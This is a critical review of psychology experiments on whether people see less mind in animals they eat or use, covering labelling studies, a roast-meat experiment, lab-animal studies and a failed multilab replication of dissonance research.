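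This is good evidence that the drop isn't only a matter of order, but Tan and colleagues also changed the picture to one that showed the slaughter. They asked about "this animal", so someone who gave the pig a low score for joy may simply have been describing the pig in the picture.

In their second study, Tan and colleagues asked about cows or pigs in general. Everyone first rated the animal in the field. Half then saw the slaughter picture, and the other half saw the field again with a text about the coming slaughter, much as in the original experiment. All these experiments are easier to compare in scale points than in Cohen's d, because Tan and colleagues seem to have calculated d from the spread of the ratings.

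| | People | Grazing | Slaughter | Drop | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, text only | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 | Grazing first |
| Jacobs and colleagues, text only | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 | Grazing first |
| Tan and colleagues, first study, slaughter picture | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 | Varied |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, slaughter picture | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 | Grazing first |
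| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 | Grazing first |

Neither explanation fits the last row well. If second ratings generally fell by 0.15, they should have done so here too, unless the long questionnaires in between led people to rate afresh. But if reading about slaughter lowers the mind people see in an animal, ratings should also have fallen here, and the drop of 0.04 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.32). The difference between the text and the picture isn't significant either (p = 0.15), so the study doesn't establish that people need to see the slaughter for their ratings to fall.

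Tan and colleagues suggest that the reminder has to be vivid, and mention that Bastian and colleagues put appetising meat in front of people. But Bastian and colleagues did that in a different experiment from the one in which students read about the abattoir. Neither those students nor the participants in the online replication had meat in front of them.

The change of question may matter more. A person might see less mind in *this cow*, because it has no future to plan for, without changing her opinion of cows. She might also rate the grazing animal higher because she has just read about it eating with its companions. None of the experiments with farm animals included a neutral description, so this could explain part of the gap.

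No large experiment has yet varied the order, kept the picture the same and changed only the text. For now, I think the five rows most likely show a real but small effect.

### Animals in laboratories

Vezirian, Bègue and Bastian (2024), in *Mindless furry test-tubes*, avoided the order problem by having separate groups rate the animal in its different roles. Their four preregistered online studies, with 3,405 participants in total, were about product testing rather than food. According to Faunalytics' *Labeling Animals As Lab Subjects Changes Perceived Sentience*, a summary for animal advocates, the participants were all omnivores whose first language was English.

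In *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals* (The Conversation, 2024), the researchers quote two of their captions. The caption for a comparison group describes a beagle as a four-legged animal that has a white, brown or black coat, is active by day and rests at night. The other describes a hamster that lives in a laboratory, where tests of medical, personal care and household products will cause organ failure, bleeding and irritation before it is put down. Participants rated the animals on 15 mental capacities, including hunger, fear, pride and planning.

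| Study | Animal | What else varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rabbit | Mild or severe suffering | Less mind in the laboratory |
| 2 | Rabbit | Suffering again, in more explicit terms | Less mind in the laboratory, however severe the suffering |
| 3 | Beagle | How responsible participants were meant to feel | Less mind in the laboratory, whatever the responsibility |
| 4 | Hamster, beagle or macaque | Species | Less mind in the laboratory, with a smaller gap for macaques |

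Faunalytics and The Conversation report the direction of these differences but not their size, which would be needed to compare them with the 0.15 points for cows and lambs. Bastian co-authored these studies and every experiment described above except the replication, which he reviewed.

The studies of laboratory animals show that the effect isn't limited to animals used for food. Bratanova and colleagues explained their result by the attention people pay to flavour and tenderness, but people have no reason to consider those qualities in a laboratory beagle. Their explanation could still work in a broader form, if any label for an animal's use draws attention to the use and away from the animal.

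Hardly any of the participants can have tested products on animals themselves. They were connected to the harm through what they bought, and in the first study the researchers raised this by asking about 15 common products, all marked as tested on animals. Most meat eaters are in a similar position, since other people do the slaughtering. If people see less mind in an animal to ease their own discomfort, they should do so more when they feel more responsible or read about worse suffering, but neither effect appeared. Faunalytics concludes that the motives behind the meat paradox don't seem to be at work here, while the researchers write in The Conversation that people are motivated to deny the animals' abilities. The evidence favours Faunalytics's conclusion only slightly, because a few lines of text may not have made anyone feel more responsible. Faunalytics suggests that people may see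 animal testing as a responsibility everyone shares.

The first study also raises a difficulty for the dissonance account's claim that seeing less mind in an animal makes harming it seem less wrong. People who read about a rabbit suffering severely in a laboratory saw less mind in it than people who saw a wild rabbit, but they were also less willing to justify the testing. Perhaps they would have objected even more if they had seen more mind in the rabbit. Vivid details of suffering could easily outweigh a small drop in perceived mind.

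The comparison animals were in the wild or in natural surroundings, so the setting changed along with the label. People may reasonably think that a rabbit raised in a cage has learned less than a wild one. A pet rabbit in a hutch would make a better comparison, because it is also captive but isn't used to test products.

In the preregistered study *Non-significant results as for the association between heart rate variability*, researchers invited 145 members of the public to give a toxic drug to what looked like a laboratory animal but was a fake. They found no significant association between objectifying laboratory animals (treating them as things) and carrying out the test, but with 145 people they could easily have missed a weak one.

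## Does eating meat, or expecting to, lower the mind people see?

In one experiment, students who expected to eat beef or lamb within minutes rated the animal's mind about a quarter of a point lower, on a 7-point scale, than they had rated a similar animal's earlier. Students who expected an apple barely changed their ratings. This is the most direct evidence that people's own conduct affects how much mind they see in an animal, because the experiments on labels changed only what people read. But only 120 students took part, and the researchers' claim that seeing less mind made the students feel better has much weaker support.

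### Dried beef or dried nuts

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked how far they felt obliged to show moral concern for animals and had them judge a cow's moral status and mental states. People who had eaten beef felt less obligation towards animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly reduced the mental capacities for suffering that people saw in the cow.

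An indirect effect comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable. In an invented example, eating beef lowers ratings of a cow's moral status by 0.5 points, and people who rate its moral status one point lower tend to rate its mind 0.4 points lower. The indirect effect is then a drop of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points, in ratings of mind. The two groups could still give the cow the same average rating for mind if something else about eating beef raised the ratings by 0.2. An indirect effect is therefore weaker evidence than a difference between the groups. The link between moral status and mind is also only a correlation, because the researchers controlled who ate beef but not how much moral status each person gave the cow.

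Moral status was probably the mediating variable. If so, the order of effects fits poorly with the dissonance account, in which a person first comes to see less mind in the animal and then sees the harm as less wrong. Eating beef would instead have lowered moral concern directly, and any change in perceived mind would have followed from that. Someone can decide that a cow matters less without changing their view of what it feels, which is closer to speciesism than to mind denial.

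Nuts are also a weak comparison, because eating dried beef reminds people that cows are food and eating nuts does not. The labelling experiments suggest that this reminder can lower ratings even when people eat nothing. Two years later, the same three researchers and Helena Radke published an experiment that dealt with this problem by making everyone think about meat.

### Roast lamb or an apple

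For this experiment, the third in their paper, Bastian and colleagues recruited 128 students at an Australian university. They described it as a study of "consumer behavior" that would test whether thinking about where food comes from affects the experience of eating it. The session ran as follows:

1. In what they took to be a separate pilot study, the students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep that spent most of its time eating grass. They rated it on 18 mental capacities, including pain, joy, planning and reasoning.
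2. They did an unrelated task for about 20 minutes.
3. They received a list of foods, several of them meat, and learned that anyone who continued would have to eat whatever the experimenter asked. Anyone who preferred not to could spend the same 15 minutes crossing out the letter "e" in a passage of text.
4. Each student who continued received a sheet with an essay topic and the name of a food. Everyone had to write about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket shelf. One group would then taste that meat, and the other would taste apples.
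5. The experimenter put a bowl of apples and a plate of roast beef or lamb with rosemary and garlic on the table, and the students wrote their essays in front of the food.
6. The experimenter left to fetch plates and cutlery. While they waited, the students rated the animal they had just written about, supposedly for another pilot study, and then filled in a questionnaire about their mood.
7. The experimenter came back and ended the study without serving anything. None of the students had guessed its purpose.

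The third step gave the students a free choice, so they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they chose. The researchers made the alternative dull so that students would want to continue. This also gave them a small excuse for agreeing to eat meat, much as $20 gave Festinger's students an excuse for lying, but both groups in the meat study had the same excuse.

Eight students refused to take part because they didn't want to eat meat, which left 120. They may have been vegetarians. They decided before the sheets went out, so their leaving should not have biased the comparison between beef or lamb and apples. But if some of them were meat eaters who found the prospect upsetting, the experiment lost the people with the most conflict to resolve, because they resolved it by declining to take part rather than by changing what they thought of cows.

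| | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |
| Expected an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |

The two groups started at about the same level (p = 0.50), and the drop in the meat group was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The key result is that the two groups' changes differed significantly, by 0.26 points (p = 0.009). The published F statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.46, so the true effect could be very small or close to half a point.

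A drop of 0.28 is the same as each student lowering five of the 18 ratings by one point, and it left the average at the middle of the scale. An average over 18 capacities can't show that the students who expected meat denied that the animal could think and feel enough to suffer, although Scientific American's *Carnivores Make Low Estimates of Animal Minds* reported that they did.

### What the apple group rules out

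The students who expected meat and those who expected an apple were all rating an animal for the second time, had just thought about how an animal becomes meat, could see the roast on the table, and had agreed to eat meat if asked. The groups differed in what they expected to eat, so that expectation is the most likely reason their ratings diverged. Without the apple group, the drop of 0.28 would be as hard to interpret as the drops in the labelling experiments.

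Expecting to eat meat could have affected the students in more than one way, however. They knew what they would eat before they began their essays, so someone about to taste lamb might have written more about packaging and less about the abattoir, or thought about the flavour while writing. Bastian and colleagues report no comparison of the essays. A difference between them would still result from expecting meat, but it wouldn't require discomfort.

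Nobody rated the same animal twice, either. Students who began with a cow wrote about lamb and then rated a sheep, and those who began with a sheep wrote about beef and then rated a cow. This shouldn't have distorted the averages, since cows and sheep received similar ratings. But it leaves open whether a student who expected lamb saw less mind in sheep alone or in farm animals generally. If the student were trying to feel better about eating lamb, the drop should be larger for sheep than for cows. A second rating of both animals would have tested that.

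The flat ratings in the apple group are also puzzling. In the same researchers' labelling experiment, meat eaters who expected to eat nothing saw less mind in an animal after reading that it would go to an abattoir. The apple group wrote a whole essay on the subject, so one would expect their ratings to fall too.

Bastian and colleagues suggest two reasons. The labelling text used words such as "killed" and "butchered", which the essay writers could avoid. The students who expected apples had also just learned they wouldn't be eating the meat, which gave them a momentary escape. Both reasons are plausible, though the researchers offered them only after seeing the results. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect of a label. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the apple group's change was about 0.14, so the result is just compatible with a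 true drop of 0.15, the size of the labelling effect in the large replication.

### Did seeing less mind make anyone feel better?

Bastian told Scientific American that people deny that animals have minds so that they can eat them "with less negative effect". The evidence for this comes from the mood questionnaire students filled in after their second rating.

Students who expected to eat meat had an average negative mood score of 2.03, and those who expected an apple scored 1.84. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.32). Across all the students, those whose ratings of mind had fallen further reported slightly less negative mood (r = −0.19, p = 0.035), so the two measures share about 4 per cent of their variation. The questionnaire also covered positive mood, but Bastian and colleagues report no results for it.

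They combined these findings in a mediation analysis. Expecting meat increased the drop in mind ratings by 0.26 points, and each extra point of drop went with 0.45 points less negative mood. The overall difference in mood was 0.19, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Effect on negative mood |
|---|---|
| By way of lower ratings of mind | 0.26 × −0.45 = −0.12 |
| Everything else about expecting meat | 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.31 |
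| Total | 0.19 |

The researchers think the prospect of eating meat made the students feel worse, and that seeing less mind in the animal relieved part of the feeling. They say they wouldn't expect an overall difference in mood, because the students could deny the animal a mind before they reported how they felt. This fits their theory, but it also means that equal moods in the two groups can't count against it, and a worse mood in the meat group would have looked like dissonance.

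The 0.31 in the table is supposed to be the discomfort that the students would have felt if they hadn't changed their view of the animal. The published correlations imply a p-value of about 0.12 for this estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that expecting meat made anyone uncomfortable, or that changing their view of the animal relieved any discomfort.

The paper gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the indirect effect as 0.01 to 0.25. That can't be right, because the indirect effect is the product of a positive coefficient and a negative one, so it must be negative. The researchers probably left out the minus signs or reversed the coding of one variable. An interval from −0.25 to −0.01 would be centred on −0.13, close to the −0.12 in the table. It would still exclude zero, but only narrowly.

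More seriously, the researchers measured mood only once, after the second rating, so they couldn't tell whether students had felt relief, which is a change in mood. A cheerful student who had lowered her rating of the sheep might have felt bad about the lamb and then got over it. Or she might never have minded, and lowered her rating because she was thinking of sheep as food. Mood could also have affected the ratings. A student who was miserable for unrelated reasons might have dwelt on what a sheep can suffer, and so kept her rating high. The correlation also includes the students who expected apples, who had no reason to feel bad about eating lamb.

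A better experiment would measure students' mood as soon as they learned what they would eat, and again at the end. In between, half would rate the animal and half would do something unrelated. If seeing less mind brings relief, the students who rated the animal should feel better by the end than the others. The experimenter could also serve the food. Bastian and colleagues conclude that denial helps people act without conflict, but they ended their study before anyone ate, so they couldn't check whether the students who saw less mind in sheep ate more lamb or enjoyed it more.

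### Measuring the conflict itself

Neither experiment measured how conflicted people felt about meat. In *Measuring the Meat Paradox*, Buttlar and Walther (2018) tried to measure this conflict by recording how people moved a computer mouse while evaluating meat and plant-based dishes. Someone torn between two answers tends to move the mouse towards one and then veer to the other. The more torn meat eaters were, the more they used moral disengagement strategies.

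In this study, people with more conflict made more excuses, whereas in the 2012 experiment, the students who lowered their ratings most reported less negative mood. Both results are consistent with dissonance theory, which holds that conflict prompts excuses and that excuses relieve conflict. Similarly, people who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't, but may feel better an hour later. A correlation measured at a single moment could be positive or negative, so it is weak evidence of whether excuses relieve conflict.

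*Disentangling the meat paradox* (Buttlar and Pauer, 2026) describes a study in which Shiva Pauer and others repeatedly questioned meat eaters during their daily lives. When these people felt dissonance about eating meat, they at first tended to deny responsibility for the choice, and their conflict eased at the same time. When the conflict returned, they didn't deny responsibility again but tended to make their attitudes more consistent with each other. Repeated questioning gives better evidence of relief than a single mood score, but the study concerns denial of responsibility, not denial of animals' minds. The conflict might also have eased on its own, without any denial.

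The experiment with roast meat and apples needs repeating. Jacobs and colleagues left it out of their replication because the other two studies were simpler and suited online participants, who could not easily be served meat. They suggest that other researchers replicate it. Buttlar and Pauer cite three papers for the claim that meat eaters experience dissonance when they eat meat or expect to. Two report the experiments of 2010 and 2012, but the third is the replication by Jacobs and colleagues, in which no participants ate meat or expected to.

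### People who change what they eat

If eating animals makes people see less mind in them, people should see more after giving up meat, and less again if they go back to it. Many people do go back and forth. Buttlar and Pauer cite a study in which 51 per cent of American vegetarians said they had eaten meat since becoming vegetarian. In another, 16 per cent of current vegetarians and vegans, and 30 per cent of former ones, had switched more than once between diets with and without meat.

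Buttlar and Pauer argue that such lapses also cause dissonance, perhaps more than meat eaters feel, because vegetarians view meat more negatively to begin with. They call for studies that follow the same people over time and mention one in which ambivalence about meat lasted for months. But someone can feel less torn about meat without changing her view of a cow's mind. Testing the dissonance account would require measuring how much mind people see in cows before and after they stop eating beef.

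Researchers can instead compare people with different diets, and the most informative comparisons have each person rate several animals. In *Minding some animals but not others*, Ioannidou and colleagues surveyed 122 meat eaters, 118 pescatarians, 138 vegetarians, 120 vegans and 60 flexitarians. Pescatarians rated aquatic animals lower on mind and moral concern, relative to farmed land animals, than the other groups did. Pescatarians and vegetarians, but not the other groups, also rated dairy cows lower than beef cows, and laying hens lower than chickens raised for meat.

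This pattern matches what people eat quite closely. Pescatarians still eat fish, and vegetarians typically consume milk and eggs. Meat eaters use all of these animals and vegans use none, so neither group has a reason to favour one kind of cow over another. As with the comparison of pigs and dogs, general fondness for animals can't easily explain the result.

People may still have chosen their diets to fit what they already believed. Someone who thinks fish feel very little has a good reason to give up beef and keep eating fish. *Perceptions of Farm Animal Sentience and Suffering*, a study of attitudes in five countries, reports that perceived sentience and attitudes to eating meat appear to influence each other. The result for dairy cows is harder to explain by prior belief, since few people can have become vegetarian because they thought a dairy cow had less of a mind than a beef cow. But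 vegetarians might picture a dairy cow as living a duller life, or a beef cow as grazing outdoors, and rate the two accordingly.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by recruiting meat eaters who are willing to give up meat for a few months and randomly choosing who stops now and who stops later. If eating meat keeps ratings of cows' minds down, the ratings should rise first among the people who stop first. The volunteers would need to avoid documentaries about farming during the study, because those could raise the ratings whether or not people were eating meat.

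## Is dissonance the cause?

Researchers have not yet shown that dissonance makes people see less mind in the animals they use. The experiment with roast meat and apples suggests that people's own conduct affects their ratings, but dissonance is only one of several possible explanations, and few studies have tested predictions that would distinguish it from the others. Dissonance theory itself also has problems. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the theory's most popular experiment in 39 laboratories and didn't find the standard result.

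### What else could lower the ratings

The table sets dissonance beside six rivals. Several of them could be true at once.

| Explanation | Why ratings of mind fall | Does it matter what the rater is about to do? | Must the rater feel bad first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The rater needs to square an act with a value | Yes | Yes |
| Moral disengagement | The rater switches off a moral standard | Yes | No |
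| Objectification | The animal's use takes up the rater's attention | Only if it draws attention to the use | No |
| Plain inference | Farmed and captive animals seem to lead duller lives | No | No |
| Category beliefs | The rater learned long ago that food animals are stupid | Only as a reminder of the category | No |
| Experimenter's wishes | The rater guesses what the study is looking for | Only as a clue | No |
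| Weakness of will | They need not fall at all | No | The rater feels bad, and goes on feeling bad |

Bratanova and colleagues attributed their tree kangaroo finding to objectification, in which someone thinking about how an animal tastes has less attention left for what it feels. This could happen without guilt or a meal. It might also explain the roast meat experiment, because a student about to taste lamb probably thinks more about its flavour than one about to taste an apple, even with the same roast in front of both. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the smell and look of a roast they will not eat, since they would attend to the meat as closely as anyone but have nothing to justify. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

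Plain inference works best as an explanation for the laboratory animals, since a caged rabbit may really have learned less than a wild one. It can't explain why students who expected to eat meat rated the animals differently from those who expected to eat apples, since both groups knew the same facts about the animals. Category beliefs don't easily explain this difference either. All the students had just written about meat, so they should all have been thinking of cows as food, though perhaps more vividly if they were about to eat meat.

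Participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Anyone who rates a grazing cow and then a cow on its way to slaughter can guess that the researchers expect a difference. The direction of the difference is harder to guess, and a participant who wanted to look kind might raise the second rating. This explanation is weaker for the roast meat experiment than for the online studies, because no student guessed the experiment's purpose.

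Moral disengagement is much harder to separate from dissonance, because both begin with a person who wants to do something that their own standards forbid. The main difference is that a person can disengage in advance and never feel discomfort. Bandura's list of ways to disengage also includes spreading the responsibility and blaming the victim. In a 2021 dissertation, *The Influence of Beliefs About Animal Agency on Moral Judgments*, Riley looked for victim-blaming in people's views of sea turtles that eat plastic straws. Political conservatives became more inclined to hold the turtles responsible, and showed less moral concern for them, whether Riley described the turtles as having free will or as lacking it. Merely mentioning free will may therefore be enough to cause the effect.

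If people do excuse themselves in this way, they do it by seeing more agency in an animal. Averaging many mental capacities into one score would hide that or make it look like the opposite of mind denial.

Unlike the other explanations, weakness of will doesn't involve mind denial. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola proposed in 2019 that meat eaters may believe that animals suffer, think they shouldn't eat them, and eat them anyway. This doesn't explain why students who expected meat lowered their ratings of animals' minds, but it fits how little they lowered them, since they still rated cows and sheep at the middle of the scale. Tan and colleagues also point out that more people keep eating meat while feeling conflicted than give it up. Many people may both see slightly less mind in the animals they eat and feel bad about eating them.

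### The predictions that would single out dissonance

If dissonance is the cause, people should lower their ratings only when they have committed to the harmful act. The roast meat experiment is the only one that varied this commitment while reminding everyone of meat. Tan and colleagues would have tested the prediction if they had asked half their participants to choose a vegetable dish, but everyone chose meat. The tree kangaroo result is hard to reconcile with the prediction, because the Americans who rated the kangaroo had no plans to eat one. Either commitment isn't necessary, or a second process, such as objectification, can lower ratings without it.

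If dissonance is the cause, discomfort should also come before people lower their ratings of an animal's mind. Nobody seems to have measured how people feel between committing to eat an animal and rating its mind, when the discomfort should be strongest.

If dissonance is the cause, denial should bring relief. Tan and colleagues have the best evidence, because in their second study people reported their negative feelings both before they learned about the slaughter and after the second rating. Those who lowered their ratings more had a smaller rise in negative feelings (a correlation of 0.20 in size, p = 0.002). In their first study, which measured feelings only once, the correlation was 0.14 and not quite significant. In the roast meat experiment it was 0.19. All three samples show a weak link, which accounts for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation.

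The link could still run the other way. The more a picture of slaughter upsets someone, the more feeling they may attribute to the cow as a result.

If dissonance is the cause, free choice should make denial stronger, because a person who had to eat the lamb can blame whoever made her. No one has tested this with meat. A researcher could tell half the students that they must taste the lamb to earn their course credit, and the other half that they will get the credit either way. The nearest result is from the studies of laboratory animals, where a text meant to make people feel more responsible for the testing had no effect on their ratings.

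Finally, people who can relieve the discomfort in some other way should have less need for denial. Dissonance researchers have two standard methods for this. One is to give people a false explanation for their unease, such as a pill that supposedly causes tension. This method also seems to be untested for meat. The other is self-affirmation, in which people think about something they value in themselves, which lets them feel like good people again without changing their view of what they did.

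Riley tried self-affirmation in an experiment about eating pigs. Some participants read that pigs are more intelligent than dogs. This made them judge eating pigs to be more wrong when they imagined how other people would see it, but not when they judged for themselves. The result repeated an earlier finding, and it suggests that people were motivated to avoid what the pigs' intelligence implied about their own behaviour. Riley expected participants to protect themselves by saying that they didn't intend to harm pigs, and expected self-affirmation to reduce such rationalising, but found no evidence of either.

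This is only weak evidence against dissonance. If learning about clever pigs didn't make people rationalise more, there was little extra rationalising for self-affirmation to reduce. Riley also studied excuses about intention, and people might have used a different excuse. Perceived intelligence only weakly predicted how much participants thought pigs suffer, so learning that pigs are clever may not have created much conflict.

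The method may not be reliable either. The best-known evidence that self-affirmation reduces attitude change comes from a 1983 paper by Claude Steele and Thomas Liu. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) report in *When Replication Fails* that two of the 1983 experiments averaged about 13 people per group in one and 6 in the other.

### Who lowers their ratings most?

Tan and colleagues reasoned that if conflict causes mind denial, the denial should be strongest in people who feel more conflict. These would be people who are more attached to meat, care more about animals, or cope less well with conflict and uncertainty. In two studies, they measured dozens of traits and attitudes and tested whether each one changed how far people's ratings fell when they learned about the slaughter.

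The table lists every trait that made a statistically significant difference in at least one study, with its p-value in each study. The trait openness/intellect covers curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas.

| Trait | Whose ratings fell more | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness/intellect as a whole | Low scorers | 0.024 | 0.104 |
| Its intellect part | Low scorers | 0.023 | 0.413 |
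| Its openness part | Low scorers | 0.512 | 0.016 |
| Emotional volatility | High scorers | 0.017 | 0.584 |
| Ability to regulate emotions | Low scorers | Not measured | 0.040 |
| Commitment to eating meat | High scorers | 0.220 | 0.015 |
| Preference for dominance of some groups over others | High scorers | 0.045 | 0.187 |
| Opposition to equality between groups | Low scorers | 0.024 | 0.540 |
| Conservatism | High scorers | 0.021 | 0.227 |
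| Traditionalism | Low scorers | 0.016 | Not measured |

No trait was significant in both studies. Before the second study, Tan and colleagues preregistered predictions that emotional volatility and intellect would matter again, and neither did. They tested 34 traits and subtraits in the first study and 32 in the second, so chance would produce three or four significant results in total. They found ten, but the tests overlap substantially, and no p-value was below 0.01. They did not correct for the number of tests because they were exploring, and they treated the first study's results as preliminary.

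The results for the political traits are probably noise. Dominance and opposition to equality are two halves of the social dominance orientation scale, but their results point in opposite directions, and the whole scale had no significant effect (p = 0.654). Conservatism and traditionalism, which are parts of the right-wing authoritarianism scale, show the same pattern. Opposite results like these often appear when a regression includes two closely related predictors.

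Openness/intellect is the most consistent of the ten, though a different part of it mattered in each study. In the first study, the ratings of people one standard deviation below average on the whole trait fell by roughly 0.4 points, while those of people one standard deviation above average hardly fell at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that open people tolerate uncertainty better and so have less need to resolve the conflict. But when they measured tolerance of ambiguity directly, it made no significant difference in either study (p = 0.679 and 0.399). Something else about open people may therefore be responsible, such as having thought more about animals beforehand and holding steadier views.

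The result for emotion regulation similarly fits dissonance, because someone who can calm herself after seeing a slaughter has less need to think that cows feel little. The result comes from a single study, with a p-value of 0.040.

Commitment to eating meat is the trait most relevant to dissonance theory. In the second study, ratings fell by about a quarter of a point among people strongly committed to meat and not at all among the least committed. Dissonance theory predicts this, because people who can't imagine giving up meat have fewer other ways to resolve the conflict. Moral disengagement predicts it too, and objectification might if keen meat eaters think more about flavour.

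The results on concern for animals fit the theory worst. A person who doesn't care about cows has no conflict to resolve, so caring more should go with more denial. Yet agreeableness, compassion, empathy and a feeling of solidarity with animals all made no detectable difference. Tan and colleagues suggest that caring people may stay conflicted, or may resolve the conflict by giving up meat. The second suggestion is reasonable, because their participants all ate meat and the people who care most about animals may already have stopped. If so, the prediction is hard to test on meat eaters. The studies could also easily have missed weak effects, since each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 or 0.23.

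Tan and colleagues conclude that the results are broadly in line with the dissonance account, which seems generous. The results for openness, emotion regulation and commitment are compatible with it, but those for animal welfare and ambiguity do not match its predictions, and both of the personality predictions the team preregistered failed.

### Conflict as ambivalence

Buttlar, Pauer and others study the conflict over meat as ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative feelings about the same thing. Unlike the conflict in the meat paradox, ambivalence can arise without people doing anything. A vegetarian who hasn't eaten bacon for ten years can still be ambivalent about it.

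Someone who is ambivalent about meat and hasn't yet ordered can settle the matter in either direction, by deciding that pigs feel little and ordering the pork, or by deciding that they feel a lot and ordering something else. Once she has ordered the pork, dissonance theory predicts that she will move only towards the view that makes it acceptable. The roast meat experiment fits this prediction better than ambivalence alone does, since all the students presumably had mixed feelings about meat but only those who expected to eat it saw less mind in the animal. However, people may feel their ambivalence most when they have to act on it, in which case the two accounts make much the same prediction.

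Ambivalence research has better tools for measuring conflict than the mood questionnaires used in studies of mind denial. Mouse tracking, for instance, could measure how torn people are as soon as they learn what they will eat, before they rate the animal. Researchers could then check whether the most torn people lowered their ratings most.

### The classic experiment in 39 laboratories

The case for dissonance as the cause of mind denial also depends on whether dissonance changes people's attitudes in general. The usual way to show this, called induced compliance, comes from Festinger's $1 and $20 experiment. Researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then measure their attitude to it. Later versions varied people's choice instead of their payment. People who feel free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should change their attitude more than people who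 were told to write it.

Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who had 30 students in three groups and found an enormous effect (d = 2.40). The new study recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries, and experts approved the design and the analysis before it began. It went like this:

1. In most laboratories, the students gave their opinion on several university policies at least a week beforehand. One of these was usually a rise in tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed.
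2. At the main session, they read that a university committee was considering the rise and wanted arguments.
3. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups had to write only arguments in favour of the rise, and the third suggested other topics for the committee to look into.
4. The experimenter reminded one of the groups arguing for the rise, and the group writing on other topics, that taking part was voluntary, and asked for their consent. The experimenter simply told the remaining group to begin.
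5. After up to five minutes of writing, the students gave their opinion of the fee rise again, and then reported how free they had felt to refuse and how they had felt while writing.

The table shows the averages. Freedom and attitude are on scales from 1 to 9, and feelings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Felt free to refuse | Attitude afterwards | Change in attitude | Uncomfortable | Conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
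| Argued for the rise, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the rise, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Students who felt freer to refuse did not change their attitude more. The difference in final attitude between the two groups arguing for the rise was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses had put the typical effect in such experiments at 0.51 or 0.81, so the experiment clearly failed to find the expected effect, and too few participants can't explain the failure. Leaving out students who refused to write or ignored the instructions didn't change the result.

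However, both groups that argued for the rise ended up less opposed to it than the group that wrote on other topics. For the group that was free to refuse, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations in final attitude and 0.31 in attitude change. Both groups also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted. These results fit versions of the theory, including the action-based model, in which inconsistency matters more than choice.

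But the discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change. Among students who argued for the rise and felt free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up more opposed to it. Dissonance theorists can read this as relief, as Bastian and colleagues did when students who saw less mind in an animal reported less negative mood. A simpler reading is that students who hated the fee rise found the essay unpleasant and kept their opinion. Vaidis and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether discomfort and attitude change should go together, go in opposite directions or be unrelated. With so little agreement on what the theory predicts, correlations like these can't do much to support it.

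### How defenders of the theory replied

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who developed the action-based model, published a reply, and Sleegers and colleagues describe and answer its objections. The most serious objection is that students whom the experimenter told to write still felt moderately free to refuse, with average ratings near the middle of the scale, so they might have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer, yet the researchers took the results as support for the theory.

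*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a commentary by Pauer and two colleagues, reanalysed the data. Students who argued for the fee rise became more favourable to it only if they said they had felt free to refuse. Pauer and colleagues take this as a sign that choice matters after all. Sleegers and colleagues answer that students who strongly opposed the rise may have felt less free and also been less willing to change their minds. Moreover, if feeling freer made people change their attitude more, the group that felt two points freer in the experiment should have changed more, but it didn't.

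Other objections concern details, such as face masks during the pandemic, essays that were too long, and a short unrelated task at the start that might have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a short task can remove dissonance, people would rarely feel it in daily life, because they are nearly always in the middle of something. The objection would also count against the roast meat experiment, in which students spent about 20 minutes on an unrelated task before learning what they would eat.

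Sleegers and colleagues agree that their result doesn't disprove dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. They are more worried about the older evidence. They looked at 104 induced-compliance studies that used essays and varied choice. Apart from their own, these studies had a median of 13.5 people per group, and none had been registered in advance. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which is typical for social psychology, and none of the older studies had that many. Pauer and colleagues have called for a wider range of methods. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint, responds with evidence from outside psychology, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

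### What the failed replication means for meat

The replication is weaker evidence against the roast meat experiment than it may seem. Bastian and colleagues varied whether students expected to do something that conflicted with their values or something harmless, not whether they had a choice. The nearest comparison in the large study, between arguing for the fee rise and writing on another topic, did show a difference.

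The tuition-fee result is also easier to explain without dissonance than the roast-meat result. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may simply persuade themselves. In the meat study, the students who expected meat and those who expected apples wrote essays on the same subject, and nobody asked either group to defend eating animals.

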